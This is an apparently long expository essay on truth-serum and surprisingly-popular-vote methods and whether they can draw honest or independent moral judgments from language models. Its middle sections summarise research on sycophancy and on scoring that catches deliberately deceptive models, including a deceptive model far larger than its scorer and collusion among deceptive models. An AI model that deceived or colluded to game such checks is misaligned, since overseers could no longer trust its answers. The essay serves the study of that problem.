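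The serum is harder to test on moral and philosophical opinions, because it is often unclear which way people would lie. In 2021 Philipp Schoenegger tried it on seven questions from philosophy journals, in which people marked their agreement on a numbered (Likert) scale. One asked whether torture is morally permissible, and others asked about moral responsibility, modesty and determinism. On four of the seven, people who took the survey with the serum answered differently from people who received ordinary pay. Schoenegger recommended the method to experimental philosophers and psychologists.

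A difference like this could have causes other than the incentive to be honest. The serum gives people a chance to earn more money, and it makes them think about how others would answer. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the study with 706 people in the UK and separated these parts. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, in a format called a registered report, and assigned people to four groups:

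| Group | Chance of a £1 bonus | Forecasts alongside each question | Told about the truth-telling algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | No |
| Extra money | Yes | No | No |
| Prediction only | No | Yes | No |
| Truth serum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The first two groups made their forecasts after they had answered all seven questions, so that everyone did the same amount of work.)

The serum group didn't differ significantly from the control group on any question. The modesty question came closest, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The torture question showed one of the smaller differences. Schoenegger and Verheyen call this a failure to replicate, though they add that their study could have missed small effects.

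The comparisons between parts are less clear. The serum group differed from the extra-money group on two questions and from the prediction-only group on one. In an unplanned analysis, the prediction-only group differed from the control group on one question, so forecasting other people's answers may change a person's own. But these tests treated one group's answers as a fixed standard. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that treat both groups as samples, no two groups differed significantly on any question.

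The second registered report found a worse result for the serum. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that most people would be reluctant to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." If the serum made people more honest, agreement should have gone up, but it went down. On a scale from 10 to 50, people with ordinary pay averaged 25.0 and people with the serum 23.1, a small to moderate effect ($d = -0.36$ for the serum groups combined). Neville and Williams had suspected that people distrust the promise of a bonus, so they paid a third group half of it midway through, and that group averaged 22.9.

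Neville and Williams offer two explanations. The serum may have backfired because people who knew an algorithm was checking their answers tried to give ones the researchers would like. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For a young and educated sample, agreeing that younger people are usually more productive at work may be the conventional reply, and disagreeing the more considered one. The data can't show which explanation is right, because there is no record of what participants really thought. Neville and Williams conclude that the results "cast serious doubt" on the method. In a review of such mechanisms, Lehmann (2024) had already found limited and generally weak evidence that they affect truth-telling.

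The surveys barely tested Prelec's theorem, so none of this refutes it. In both registered reports, the researchers told participants only that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third or half would get a bonus. Participants didn't see the formula, so any who responded were responding to a claim that someone could tell if they lied. Paying only the top scorers also changes the incentive, because someone trying to finish in the top third may do better with a risky answer than with the one that has the highest expected score.

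### What could pay a model

A language model has no use for money. A developer could paste the paragraph about MIT researchers into a prompt, and the model's answers might change, but any text can have that effect, and the model would get no reward for answering honestly. The closest equivalent to payment is training, in which a score changes the model itself and makes high-scoring answers more likely in future, whether or not the model understands the score or believes in it.

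Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained models directly on the truth serum score. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions on general knowledge, science, health and similar topics, each with a user's stated opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They treated the 64 responses as the group, computed each one's score with $\alpha = 1$, and trained the model to favour those that scored above the group's average. They did this without using the correct answers.

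The main model was SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Before training, it changed its answer on 23 per cent of test questions when the user's opinion was added. After training, it did so on 4 per cent, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Training on the correct answers did about as well. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance.

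The benefit depended on both parts of the score. It disappeared without the prediction score, because nothing kept the forecasts close to the actual shares. But a rival scoring rule that uses no forecasts, and gives higher scores to rarer answers that agree with another response, also worked. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the premium for rarity produces the benefit, which would make the forecasts less essential than Prelec's theory suggests.

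They prove that, in a large group, a response that follows the user scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own belief. They don't prove that training on the score will make the model honest. The score can't distinguish a model that always reports its belief from one that always reports the opposite, so they rely on a trained model starting out close to honest. When all the responses in a group agree, they score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Two of the runs got stuck in this state.

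Mytsyk and colleagues say that the score draws on the model's own belief, whatever training has left behind. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't mean that the score detects correct answers. SmolLM3-3B had apparently learned many of the correct answers but changed them when the user disagreed. On a moral question, training on human labels may have left little except a forecast of what raters approve, so a model that stopped deferring to the user could still defer to the raters.

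The scoring creates another problem for comparing a model's verdict with its forecast of human verdicts. The prompt asks how many *people* would answer "true", but the score compares that forecast with the model's own 64 answers. Mytsyk and colleagues use the model's answers as a stand-in for people's and list this as a limitation. If a model disagreed with its raters about a moral case, this reward would push it to forecast its own answers instead of theirs. The gap between its verdict and its forecast would shrink without the model learning anything about ethics or the raters.

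### Scoring answers with a much smaller model

Truth serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score a report by how it relates to other people's reports, without needing a known right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a peer prediction method in which a separate model, called the expert, makes all the forecasts, so the models being scored make none.

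To score one model's answer $A_s$, they measure how much it helps the expert predict another model's answer $A_t$ to the same question:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

Qiu and colleagues first show the expert three earlier questions with the answers of two students, Alice and Bob. They then show it the new question and Alice's answer, and record the probability it gives to Bob's exact answer, word by word. They repeat this without Alice's answers. If Bob's answer is four times as probable with Alice's answers as without them, she scores $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. They add up the scores over all pairs of models, and over all experts if there are several.

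An honest and informative answer should help, because it bears on the question that Bob is also answering. If all the models and experts share a prior, honesty is again an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, if there are many models and experts and their disagreements are bounded.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score could tell honest answers from deceptive ones, which they mostly produced by instructing a model to give false but convincing answers. The usual alternative, having a model read and grade each answer, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction worked even when the deceptive model was over 100 times the size of the expert, and it tended to work better as the difference in size grew. They explain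 this with a courtroom analogy. A juror who can't work out the case alone has to rely on the witness, so a lie visibly worsens that juror's predictions. The same lie makes little difference to a juror who hardly needs the witness.

The advantage varied with the models paired. In direct comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions (50 per cent would be chance). When the expert had 7 billion parameters, ordinary grading correlated better with the correctness of individual answers than peer prediction did (0.24 against −0.16).

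Qiu and colleagues then used the score for training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Next they collected answers from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. Training the model to prefer the high-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

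This shows that a weak model can help undo deception that researchers have trained into a model that can still answer correctly. The outcome is less clear when most of the models are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models gave them. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, but Qiu and colleagues have no general guarantee against collusion, because their theorems cover only one model departing from honesty while the others stay honest.

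Models can all make the same mistake without colluding. If every model learned the same prejudice from the same raters, one model's prejudiced answer would predict the next model's very well and could earn a high score.

None of the experiments was designed to test moral judgment. The 37,079 questions cover 85 domains, including philosophy and law, but all come from tests with an answer key, which Qiu and colleagues used to check the results but not to compute the score. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics, which would be a serious obstacle in ethics.

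## Applying the method to a single model and to moral questions

Surprisingly popular voting compares a vote with people's forecasts of that vote. A single model gives one verdict and one forecast, so there is no vote to compare the forecast with. Even with a crowd, the method may not suit moral questions, because its proof relies on assumptions that are easier to accept for factual questions, such as which city is a state's capital, than for moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to kill rats.

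### A crowd of one

In the worked example, a woman who votes no on Philadelphia gives "no" a probability of 73 per cent and forecasts that 68 per cent of people will vote yes. Both figures come from the same recollection, so she would report the same figures whether or not "no" is correct.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 questions like this one and put each to a different person. "Yes" is correct on 600 of them and "no" on 400. Sixty people vote no where "yes" is correct, and 160 vote no where "no" is correct. Of these 220 no voters, 73 per cent are right. All 220 make the same forecast, so the researchers can't use the forecast to pick out the 160 who are right. With a large crowd for each question, they could work out the correct answer from the votes.

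With one respondent, the existing methods give trivial results. The woman's "no" is 100 per cent of the vote and she forecast 32 per cent for it, so "no" is surprisingly popular, but "yes" would also have been surprisingly popular if she had voted yes. The weighted average that Martinie and colleagues use to find experts returns her own probability unchanged. The truth serum (with $\alpha = 1$) gives her an information score of 1.14 and a prediction score of −1.14, and the two scores would sum to zero whatever she said. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls it a major drawback that the serum needs a large pool of respondents so that researchers can compare the forecasts with actual frequencies.

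Prelec and colleagues don't discuss a crowd of one, but their model implies a general point about it. Let $E$ be all the evidence a respondent has, and $q$ the probability she gives to her answer on that evidence. As in the proof, $a$ is the answer's vote share if it is correct and $b$ its share if it isn't. Her forecast is

$$m = q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

She has worked out $m$ from $E$, so adding $m$ to her evidence changes nothing:

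$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid E, m) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid E) = q.$$

The same is true of the gap, $q - m$, which for this woman is $0.73 - 0.32 = 0.41$. If her beliefs are coherent, noticing that most people disagree with her can't make her more confident, because her confidence already reflects everything that went into the forecast.

Even without knowing how she reached her verdict, an outsider can tell that she didn't copy it from her forecast, because she expected most people to say yes and said no herself. Agreement between verdict and forecast is less informative, since a yes voter who expects an 81 per cent yes vote may have copied the forecast or may remember reading about Pennsylvania.

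The same reasoning applies to a model. If its verdict is that killing rats with traps is wrong, and its forecast is that 30 per cent of its raters will agree, the verdict isn't simply a forecast of those raters' majority view. The verdict may still be a forecast of another group's view, such as that of moral philosophers, and it may be mistaken.

An outsider could learn more from the gap if the model's beliefs aren't coherent. Some models might claim 95 per cent confidence in nearly everything. If such a model were right more often when it expected people to disagree, the forecast would contain information missing from its stated confidence. But researchers could discover this only from a long record of questions with known answers, and they have no such record for ethics.

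### Four ways to restore a crowd

Researchers can add the model to a panel of people. In a panel of 100, its vote moves the result by about a percentage point, so the result still mostly reflects the people's verdicts. Researchers can then score the model like any other member, by checking its forecasts against the actual vote and seeing whether, over many cases, it tends to give answers that are more common than the panel predicted. In the earlier example where 60 per cent of a group thinks killing rats is wrong, a model that said "wrong" would earn an information score of 0.34, the same as Ana and anyone else who said "wrong", whatever their reason. A model that had only guessed which way the panel would lean would earn that score too. The model has also probably learned from text by people much like the rest of the panel. If its verdict is a forecast of theirs, its vote counts their opinions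 a second time.

Researchers can also question one model many times and treat the answers as a crowd, as Mytsyk and colleagues did with 64 responses. They model each response as a random draw from a distribution $w$, which represents the belief the model acquired in training. All the responses come from the same model and prompt, so they automatically share a prior. A single response doesn't reveal $w$, just as one toss doesn't reveal a coin's bias, so the model can mispredict its other responses.

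But drawing more responses only makes the estimate of $w$ more precise. If training has left a model with an 80 per cent chance of calling an act wrong, about 80 per cent of 64,000 responses will call it wrong, whether or not it is. We can use these responses to measure how settled a verdict is and how well the model predicts its own answers, but not to tell whether its verdicts reflect anything its raters don't know.

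Theory also gives a reason to expect little from forecasts here. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a majority vote is the best way to combine the answers of equally accurate respondents whose errors are independent, and gives repeated samples of one model as an example. In practice, samples of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, and a majority vote would then repeat them.

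Several different models might make more varied mistakes than a single model. Ai and colleagues adapt the surprisingly popular rule to such a group by estimating, from answers to other questions, how often one model says A when another says B. This estimate serves as the prediction, so no model has to make a forecast. They then compare the rule with majority voting by the correct answer's average lead. The lead is measured over the predicted vote for the rule and over an even split for majority voting, and it is never larger under the rule. They explain that the rule corrects biases shared by a crowd, and that such biases are weaker in capable models than in people.

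That explanation is plausible for questions with an answer key, but moral questions could easily be different. Companies train their models on overlapping text and on ratings from similar people, so the models could well share a moral bias. Researchers also can't weight the models by accuracy instead, because estimating accuracy directly takes an answer key. Ai and colleagues' best rule depends on those estimates. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, the rule follows the stronger model even when both of the others disagree.

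Small groups are another problem. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined marks from three models and left open whether the models were independent. With three voters, an answer's share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, and the study dropped the usual comparison of votes with forecasts because it assumes a large panel. The replacement method averages the models' predicted distributions of marks and picks the most likely mark, so it no longer looks for a mark that is more popular than forecast. The study describes its results as exploratory.

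The remaining option leaves the model out of the crowd. A human panel votes on each case and forecasts the vote, and researchers compare the model's verdict with the panel's surprisingly popular answer. The useful cases are *split items*, on which the majority answer differs from an independent reference answer, here the surprisingly popular one. Suppose 40 per cent of a panel says that killing rats is wrong, but the panel's average forecast was 25 per cent. "Wrong" is then surprisingly popular although most of the panel rejects it, and a model that copies the majority will say "not wrong".

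If a model often sides with the surprisingly popular answer on such items, it departs from its raters in the direction their own votes and forecasts indicate. The other three crowds can't provide evidence of this. But the finding would matter only if surprisingly popular answers to moral questions tend to be better than majority answers.

### Does the proof cover moral questions?

The proof assumes that one answer is correct, which moral realists can accept. People who define a better verdict as the one raters would reach after reflection can accept it too, if they treat the possible conclusions of that reflection as the possible answers. But if majority opinion determines what is wrong, the rule makes a mistake every time it overturns a majority. For someone who thinks that no moral answer is correct, a surprisingly popular verdict is just an opinion that is more popular than people predicted.

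Philosophers who study the wisdom of crowds in ethics have mostly considered majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that large groups answer yes-or-no questions reliably if their members judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If eleven people are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time, but this falls to 8 per cent if each is right 30 per cent of the time. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that moral realists can't take voters' competence for granted, because if moral truth doesn't depend on what people think, most people may be bad at finding it.

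This objection only partly applies to the surprisingly popular rule, which can work even when most people are wrong. In the Philadelphia example, it correctly picks "no" although only 40 per cent of people vote for it. The rule does require an answer to attract more votes when that answer is correct than when it isn't. It could therefore work even if people were mostly wrong about ethics, as long as moral truth had some influence on what they believe. If moral truth has no influence, the vote is the same whichever answer is correct, and comparing the vote with a forecast reveals nothing about ethics.

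Respondents would also need to know how strong that influence is. Anyone can imagine Pennsylvania with a different capital and guess how people would vote, but it is harder to imagine a world just like ours except that cruelty is fine. This difficulty doesn't by itself rule out the method. The number 91 couldn't have been prime either, but people can still forecast how many others will think it is, and those who spot that it equals 7 × 13 will expect many others to miss this. However, everyone understands that some people learn the truth about 91 by doing the division, while philosophers disagree about whether anything comparable happens in ethics.

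Moral opinions are often not independent either, since they spread through families, churches, political parties and the media. Some philosophers therefore doubt that Condorcet's theorem applies to moral judgments, and the surprisingly popular rule has the same problem.

A shared prior is perhaps the hardest assumption to defend. In Prelec and colleagues' model, people disagree only because they have different private evidence, so two respondents who told each other everything they knew would agree. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania would change their answer on learning that the capital is Harrisburg. But two people can know the same facts about rats and traps, understand each other's arguments and still disagree, because one of them gives a rat's suffering much more weight. The proof does not cover such a disagreement unless that difference in weight is itself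 evidence about what is right.

### The confident sect

Like the people who have heard of Harrisburg, moral dissenters often know that they are in a minority, but this doesn't make them right. Suppose a tenth of a town belongs to a sect that thinks whistling is wrong. Its members know they are unusual and correctly forecast that 10 per cent of the town will condemn whistling. The result then depends on what their neighbours expect:

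| What the neighbours know of the sect | Their forecast for "wrong" | Average forecast | Actual vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few have heard of it | 2% | 2.8% | 10% | Wrong |
| They know its true size | 10% | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| They overestimate it | 20% | 19% | 10% | Not wrong |

The sect's answer wins if the sect keeps quiet and loses if it often appears in the newspapers. Whether whistling is wrong doesn't affect the result, because the same tenth of the town would condemn it either way. This violates the assumption that an answer gets more votes when it is correct.

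Excluding confident minorities would not solve the problem, because someone who condemned slavery where nearly everyone accepted it would also have expected to be outvoted. With the same votes and forecasts, that person's group and the sect would get the same result, and researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart. They could have both sides explain their reasons and then vote again. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital change their answer when they learn it is Harrisburg, whereas the sect's neighbours may hear all its reasons and remain unconvinced. This test isn't conclusive, since people can also persuade each other of falsehoods, but it gives researchers a way to look for evidence that one side has and the other lacks.

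The problem is worse for a single model. A model that had picked up the sect's view would call whistling wrong and forecast that almost nobody would agree. The gap between its verdict and its forecast would be close to the maximum, and would come only from what it had read.

Prelec and colleagues are more optimistic about questions that nobody can check. They compare their method with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A market can't settle a bet on what would have happened under a different law, but the surprisingly popular rule "accepts non-verifiable propositions", including ones about public policy, history and law. Anyone can collect votes and forecasts on such questions, but whether the result is likely to be correct depends on the question. If a court wants to know who forged a will, there is a fact that some people may know. But people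 asked whether a sentence was too harsh may disagree about what punishment is for, which brings back the problem of a shared prior.

Artistic merit raises the same difficulty. Prelec and colleagues collected thumbs-up votes and forecasts but didn't use them. They could have used them to calculate which works were surprisingly popular with art professionals or with MIT students, but not which works were good. They say that their claims are theoretical and don't guarantee success in practice.

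### What philosophers expected other philosophers to say

No one appears to have published a surprisingly popular vote designed for moral questions. The closest thing is a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, described in *What philosophers believe*. In the main survey, 931 philosophers at selected departments answered 30 questions. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran a companion survey, *The Philosophical Metasurvey*, in which 216 members of this group estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

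One question was about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Others asked whether moral realism is true and which general theory of ethics is best. Deontology makes duties central, consequentialism judges acts by their results, and virtue ethics starts from good character. These are the shares among philosophers who chose one of the listed answers (the virtue ethics figures are what remains after subtracting the other two theories):

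| Answer | Average forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 70.5% | 89.9% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Deontology | 34.4% | 38.3% |
| Consequentialism | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Virtue ethics | 24.1% | 26.8% |

Diverting the trolley and moral realism were both surprisingly popular, but they were also the majority answers, so the rule wouldn't have changed either result. Philosophers expected consequentialism to be the most popular moral theory, but deontology was. Deontology and virtue ethics were both more popular than forecast. Choosing between them would require the full score for questions with three or more answers, which needs separate forecasts from the supporters of each theory.

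The 19-point surprise on the trolley question is not reliable evidence that diverting the trolley is right, because the philosophers were poor forecasters in general, with an average error of about 15 points across all the questions. They also underestimated support for their own views by an average of 2.5 points, whereas the ideal respondents in Prelec and colleagues' model would make no such error on average over many questions. This may be partly because the philosophers underestimated the majority view on most questions, and the majority view is by definition the one most of them held. Either way, an answer can be more popular than forecast simply because people don't know what their colleagues think.

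### What a model could know that its raters don't

If a gap carries moral information, that information may come from the large number of people whose writing the model has learned from. When a model answers immediately, without reasoning step by step, it may be combining what many texts say rather than weighing the evidence. It would plausibly give more weight to relevant texts and to the kinds of source that led to correct answers in training. On factual questions this can be more accurate than most individuals, much as an average of many forecasts is more accurate than most forecasters.

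Combining many raters' opinions cancels out mistakes that vary between raters, such as misreading a case or pressing the wrong button. A model trained on thousands of labels can therefore be more reliable than any one rater, and it can correctly disagree with a rater without having any information that the raters lack as a group. But combining opinions doesn't remove a prejudice that all the raters share.

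A model's training text also includes the work of people who never rated it, such as writers from other countries and centuries and people subjected to practices that others defended. Some of them may have noticed things the raters missed, but it is hard to decide which ones to trust. Developers can reward correct answers to factual questions, and a model may learn from this to rely on encyclopedias more than on gossip. But the reward for moral answers usually comes from raters or written principles, so a model may learn to rely on the sources its raters already agree with.

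Text contains forecasts of other people's opinions as well as the writer's own, in phrases such as "I know most people will disagree, but" and "everyone knows that". A model could in principle learn from these which views are more common than people assume. Its verdicts might then reflect something like the surprisingly popular answer, along with a bias toward sects that keep their views to themselves. Whether any model does this is speculation.

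Reasoning is another possible source of a gap between a model's own verdict and its forecast. The American panel that condemned trapping stray cats but accepted trapping rats may have had a good reason for the difference, or may never have compared the two. A model that works through both cases could find a conflict and revise one of its verdicts, using only principles that the panel accepts. This explains a gap only if the reasoning produces the verdict. Models sometimes write an argument for an answer they would have given anyway, although reasoning written before the answer is more likely to affect it.

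The easiest advantage to check is knowledge of ordinary facts. Someone who approves of killing rats with traps may be picturing a spring trap that breaks the animal's neck. A model may also consider glue traps, which can leave a rat stuck for hours before it dies. If that explains why the model disagrees with its raters, researchers can tell the raters about glue traps and ask them again.

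## Experiments that treat several model answers as a crowd

Researchers have tested the surprisingly popular rule on crowds of answers from one or several language models, always using questions with known correct answers. So far the rule has not reliably beaten a majority vote, largely because models tend to make the same mistakes. If it can't find the correct answers to these questions, it is hard to trust on moral questions, where nobody can count its errors.

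### An early success with popular misconceptions

A language model can give a false answer a high probability just because people often repeat it. Goel, in *On The Truthfulness of ‘Surprisingly Likely’ Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), tried to correct for this without asking a model to forecast anything. For each candidate answer $r$ to a question $q$, Goel calculated

$$\frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{?})},$$

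the answer's probability after the question divided by its probability after a bare question mark. The method picks the answer with the highest ratio.

Suppose the question is which Dutch city is the seat of government, and a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 50 per cent and The Hague 30 per cent. After a bare question mark, it gives Amsterdam 0.1 per cent and The Hague 0.01 per cent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 500 for Amsterdam and 3,000 for The Hague, so the method correctly picks The Hague. The first probability serves as the vote and the second as the forecast.

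Goel's main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. With LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, the most probable candidate answer was correct on 34 per cent of questions, and the answer with the highest ratio was correct on 58 per cent. But long answers have lower probabilities because they contain more words, and adjusting for length alone raised the first score to 54 per cent. Most of the gain for this model may therefore have come from no longer penalising long answers. The length adjustment didn't help the older GPT-2 models, but the ratio still raised their scores by 9 to 16 points.

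The test also favours unusual answers. Goel could reach 66 per cent by taking a long shortlist of probable answers and choosing the one with the lowest probability when the prompt was only a question mark, although this nearly ignores the question. The ratio did badly where the obvious answer was right. On questions like "Are all real numbers real numbers?", it cut LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 86 to 29 per cent. On two ordinary commonsense tests, it mostly produced small to moderate gains.

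Goel did not study opinions, and the ratio would be hard to interpret for them because an answer's probability after a bare question mark depends on how common its wording is. "It is wrong to kill rats with traps" may be a rare sentence even if most people agree with it.

### Asking models to forecast other models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked for actual forecasts. They put questions with two possible answers to five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for the answer, a second asked what percentage of language models would answer yes, and a third asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. They collected 25 responses to each prompt at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

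The questions included 100 factual ones from BoolQ, 100 from Com2Sense about whether an everyday scenario makes sense, 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

The forecasts came from a separate prompt, so researchers can't match them to individual votes. They can still apply the two-answer rule, which needs only the average forecast. But they can't check whether correct votes were paired with forecasts that most votes would go the other way, as they were among the people who had heard of Harrisburg.

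The table gives the percentage of questions that each model's 25 answers got right at the higher temperature, first by majority vote and then by the surprisingly popular rule:

| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 / 60 | – | 54 / 52 | 29 / 29 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 80 / 80 | 39 / 45 | 49 / 48 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80 / 82 | 41 / 46 | 45 / 50 | 9 / 8 |
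| Qwen3-32B | 77 / 76 | 28 / 33 | 50 / 50 | 25 / 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 / 72 | 77 / 75 | 52 / 52 | 20 / 25 |

With so few questions, chance could easily produce most of these differences. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried picking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting them by predicted popularity, but none of these helped consistently. Weighting by predicted popularity raised Gemma's score on BoolQ from 61 to 70 per cent and lowered GPT-oss-20B's from 80 to 67. No method was consistently best when they pooled all five models, which gave 125 votes per question.

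Every method performed at chance on future events. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat this as a strict test because a good method should find any hidden expertise in the crowd. But the individual models also performed at chance, so there may have been no expertise to find.

On Com2Sense, GPT-oss-20B's individual answers were right 62.5 per cent of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 39 per cent of questions. That is possible only if many of the wrong majorities were narrow. Narrow majorities should flip often when researchers sample again, but the majority answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5 per cent of cases. A fault in reading or scoring the answers seems a more likely explanation, so the rule's apparent gains on this set deserve little weight.

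### Worse than a coin

The problem with Humanity's Last Exam is that individual answers from the five models were right between 10 and 28 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed, which helps explain the low scores.

In their main text, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that doing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule gets 80 per cent of these questions right. They conclude that the surprise signal favours wrong answers on this exam. In an appendix, they write that the rule "yields large gains" on the same exam.

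Both statements could be true of the pooled crowd. The paper reports an accuracy of 5.7 per cent, or 2 questions out of 35, without naming the method. If that is the pooled majority vote, the surprisingly popular rule would get about 7 right, more than 2 but still far fewer than a coin flip would. The results for single models show no such gain, except perhaps for Qwen3-235B.

Either way, the exam is a poor test of the rule. If the majority gets 2 questions right, always choosing the opposite of the majority gets 33 right without using any forecasts. A reversed rule's success is therefore better evidence of how the exam's makers chose the questions than of whether surprise is a useful signal.

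### Repeated and shared mistakes

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, whatever the question, a majority of 25 answers will be right about 85 per cent of the time. If the model instead always gets the same 60 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong, the majority will be right 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single answer.

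*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Yi Liu, 2026) shows how to distinguish random errors from stable ones by asking a model each question twice and checking both answers against an answer key. In the paper's example, both answers are right on 36 per cent of questions if the errors are random, and on 60 per cent if they are stable. Without a key, researchers can see whether a model gives the same answer twice, but not whether that answer is wrong.

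The models in *Consensus is Not Verification* mostly gave the same answers when sampled repeatedly. Across all questions, changing the temperature altered a model's majority answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. When a question has only two answers, any two models that get it wrong must give the same answer, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked at mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers. When several models got the same problem wrong on MATH, a standard set of such problems, they gave the same wrong answer in 53 per cent of cases. The researchers also cite evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, so better models may not remove these shared mistakes.

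To test whether shared knowledge explains the agreement between models, researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Knowledge couldn't help with this task, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. If both models in a pair chose each of the four letters equally often, a correlation of 0.35 would mean they chose the same letter for about half the strings instead of a quarter.

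Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to biases that the models share. The models must have responded in similar ways to the strings themselves. They may, for example, have tended to choose a letter that appeared in the string. A shared tendency to pick one particular letter wouldn't explain the agreement, because Cohen's kappa, the measure used, discounts agreement that comes from how often each model picks each letter overall.

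### Predicting the crowd is easier than finding the truth

The central finding of *Consensus is Not Verification* is that models are better at predicting what other models will answer than at identifying the correct answer. Their forecasts of the models' vote closely matched the actual vote, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were correct.

A model may be able to forecast other models' answers without knowing much about them. If they resemble it, it can assume that they will answer as it does, and its forecast will be accurate even when all of them are wrong. Human raters resemble a model less than other models do, so forecasting models well doesn't show that a model can forecast people.

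The comparison is also between two different skills, estimating a percentage of yes votes and rating one's own confidence. A model could answer most questions correctly and still rate its confidence poorly.

Even so, the finding makes the worry that a model will merely reproduce its raters' judgments more serious. If predicting those judgments is also easier than judging well, training on them may well produce a model that only predicts them.

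Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest a more modest use for these forecasts. A confident forecast of agreement can accompany a shared mistake, so developers could use such forecasts to flag risky questions and have the model look up evidence or hand the question to someone else.

### A truth serum for code reviewers

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Shuo Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items. Liu combined their judgments with several versions of Bayesian truth serum and with the surprisingly popular rule. All of these methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

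The methods probably agreed on nearly all of the 871 code reviews, so the reported gap may well rest on a handful of them. For the surprisingly popular rule, Shuo Liu reports a statistically significant difference from the majority vote, with a p-value of 0.0078. An exact test gives that value, $2 \times (1/2)^8$, if the rule and the majority vote differed on only eight reviews and the majority was right on all eight. Eight reviews are 0.9 per cent of the total, which fits the reported gap.

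The serum was better calibrated than majority voting, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A method that gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 right is overconfident by 10 points. Expected calibration error averages such differences over all levels of confidence, and the serum lowered it by 21 to 32 per cent compared with majority voting. Liu attributes this to the serum pulling extreme scores towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but lowers accuracy somewhat. Other ways of lowering an overconfident panel's confidence might have a similar effect, so better calibration doesn't show that the forecasts helped identify correct answers.

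Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to the models' overlapping training text, their lack of strategic behavior, and stated confidences that don't form a consistent set of beliefs. The overlapping text and inconsistent confidences are plausible causes, but a lack of strategic behavior shouldn't make the answers worse, because a model with no incentive to lie doesn't need the serum's reward for honesty.

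### Reversing the rule

Ai and colleagues beat majority voting with a method they call Inverse Surprising Popularity. As in their version of the ordinary rule, they use counts instead of forecasts. They shuffle the order of the options and count how often the models' answers coincide over many questions, which doesn't require an answer key.

For a given question, the ordinary rule uses the counts to predict each model's vote from the answers the other models gave. The inverse rule predicts it from the answers they *didn't* give. If Model 2 answers yes, the inverse rule predicts Model 1's vote from how Model 1 usually votes when Model 2 answers no. Both rules average the predictions of each model's vote over the other models, add up the averages to get an expected number of votes for each answer, and choose the answer whose actual vote count exceeds the expected number by the most.

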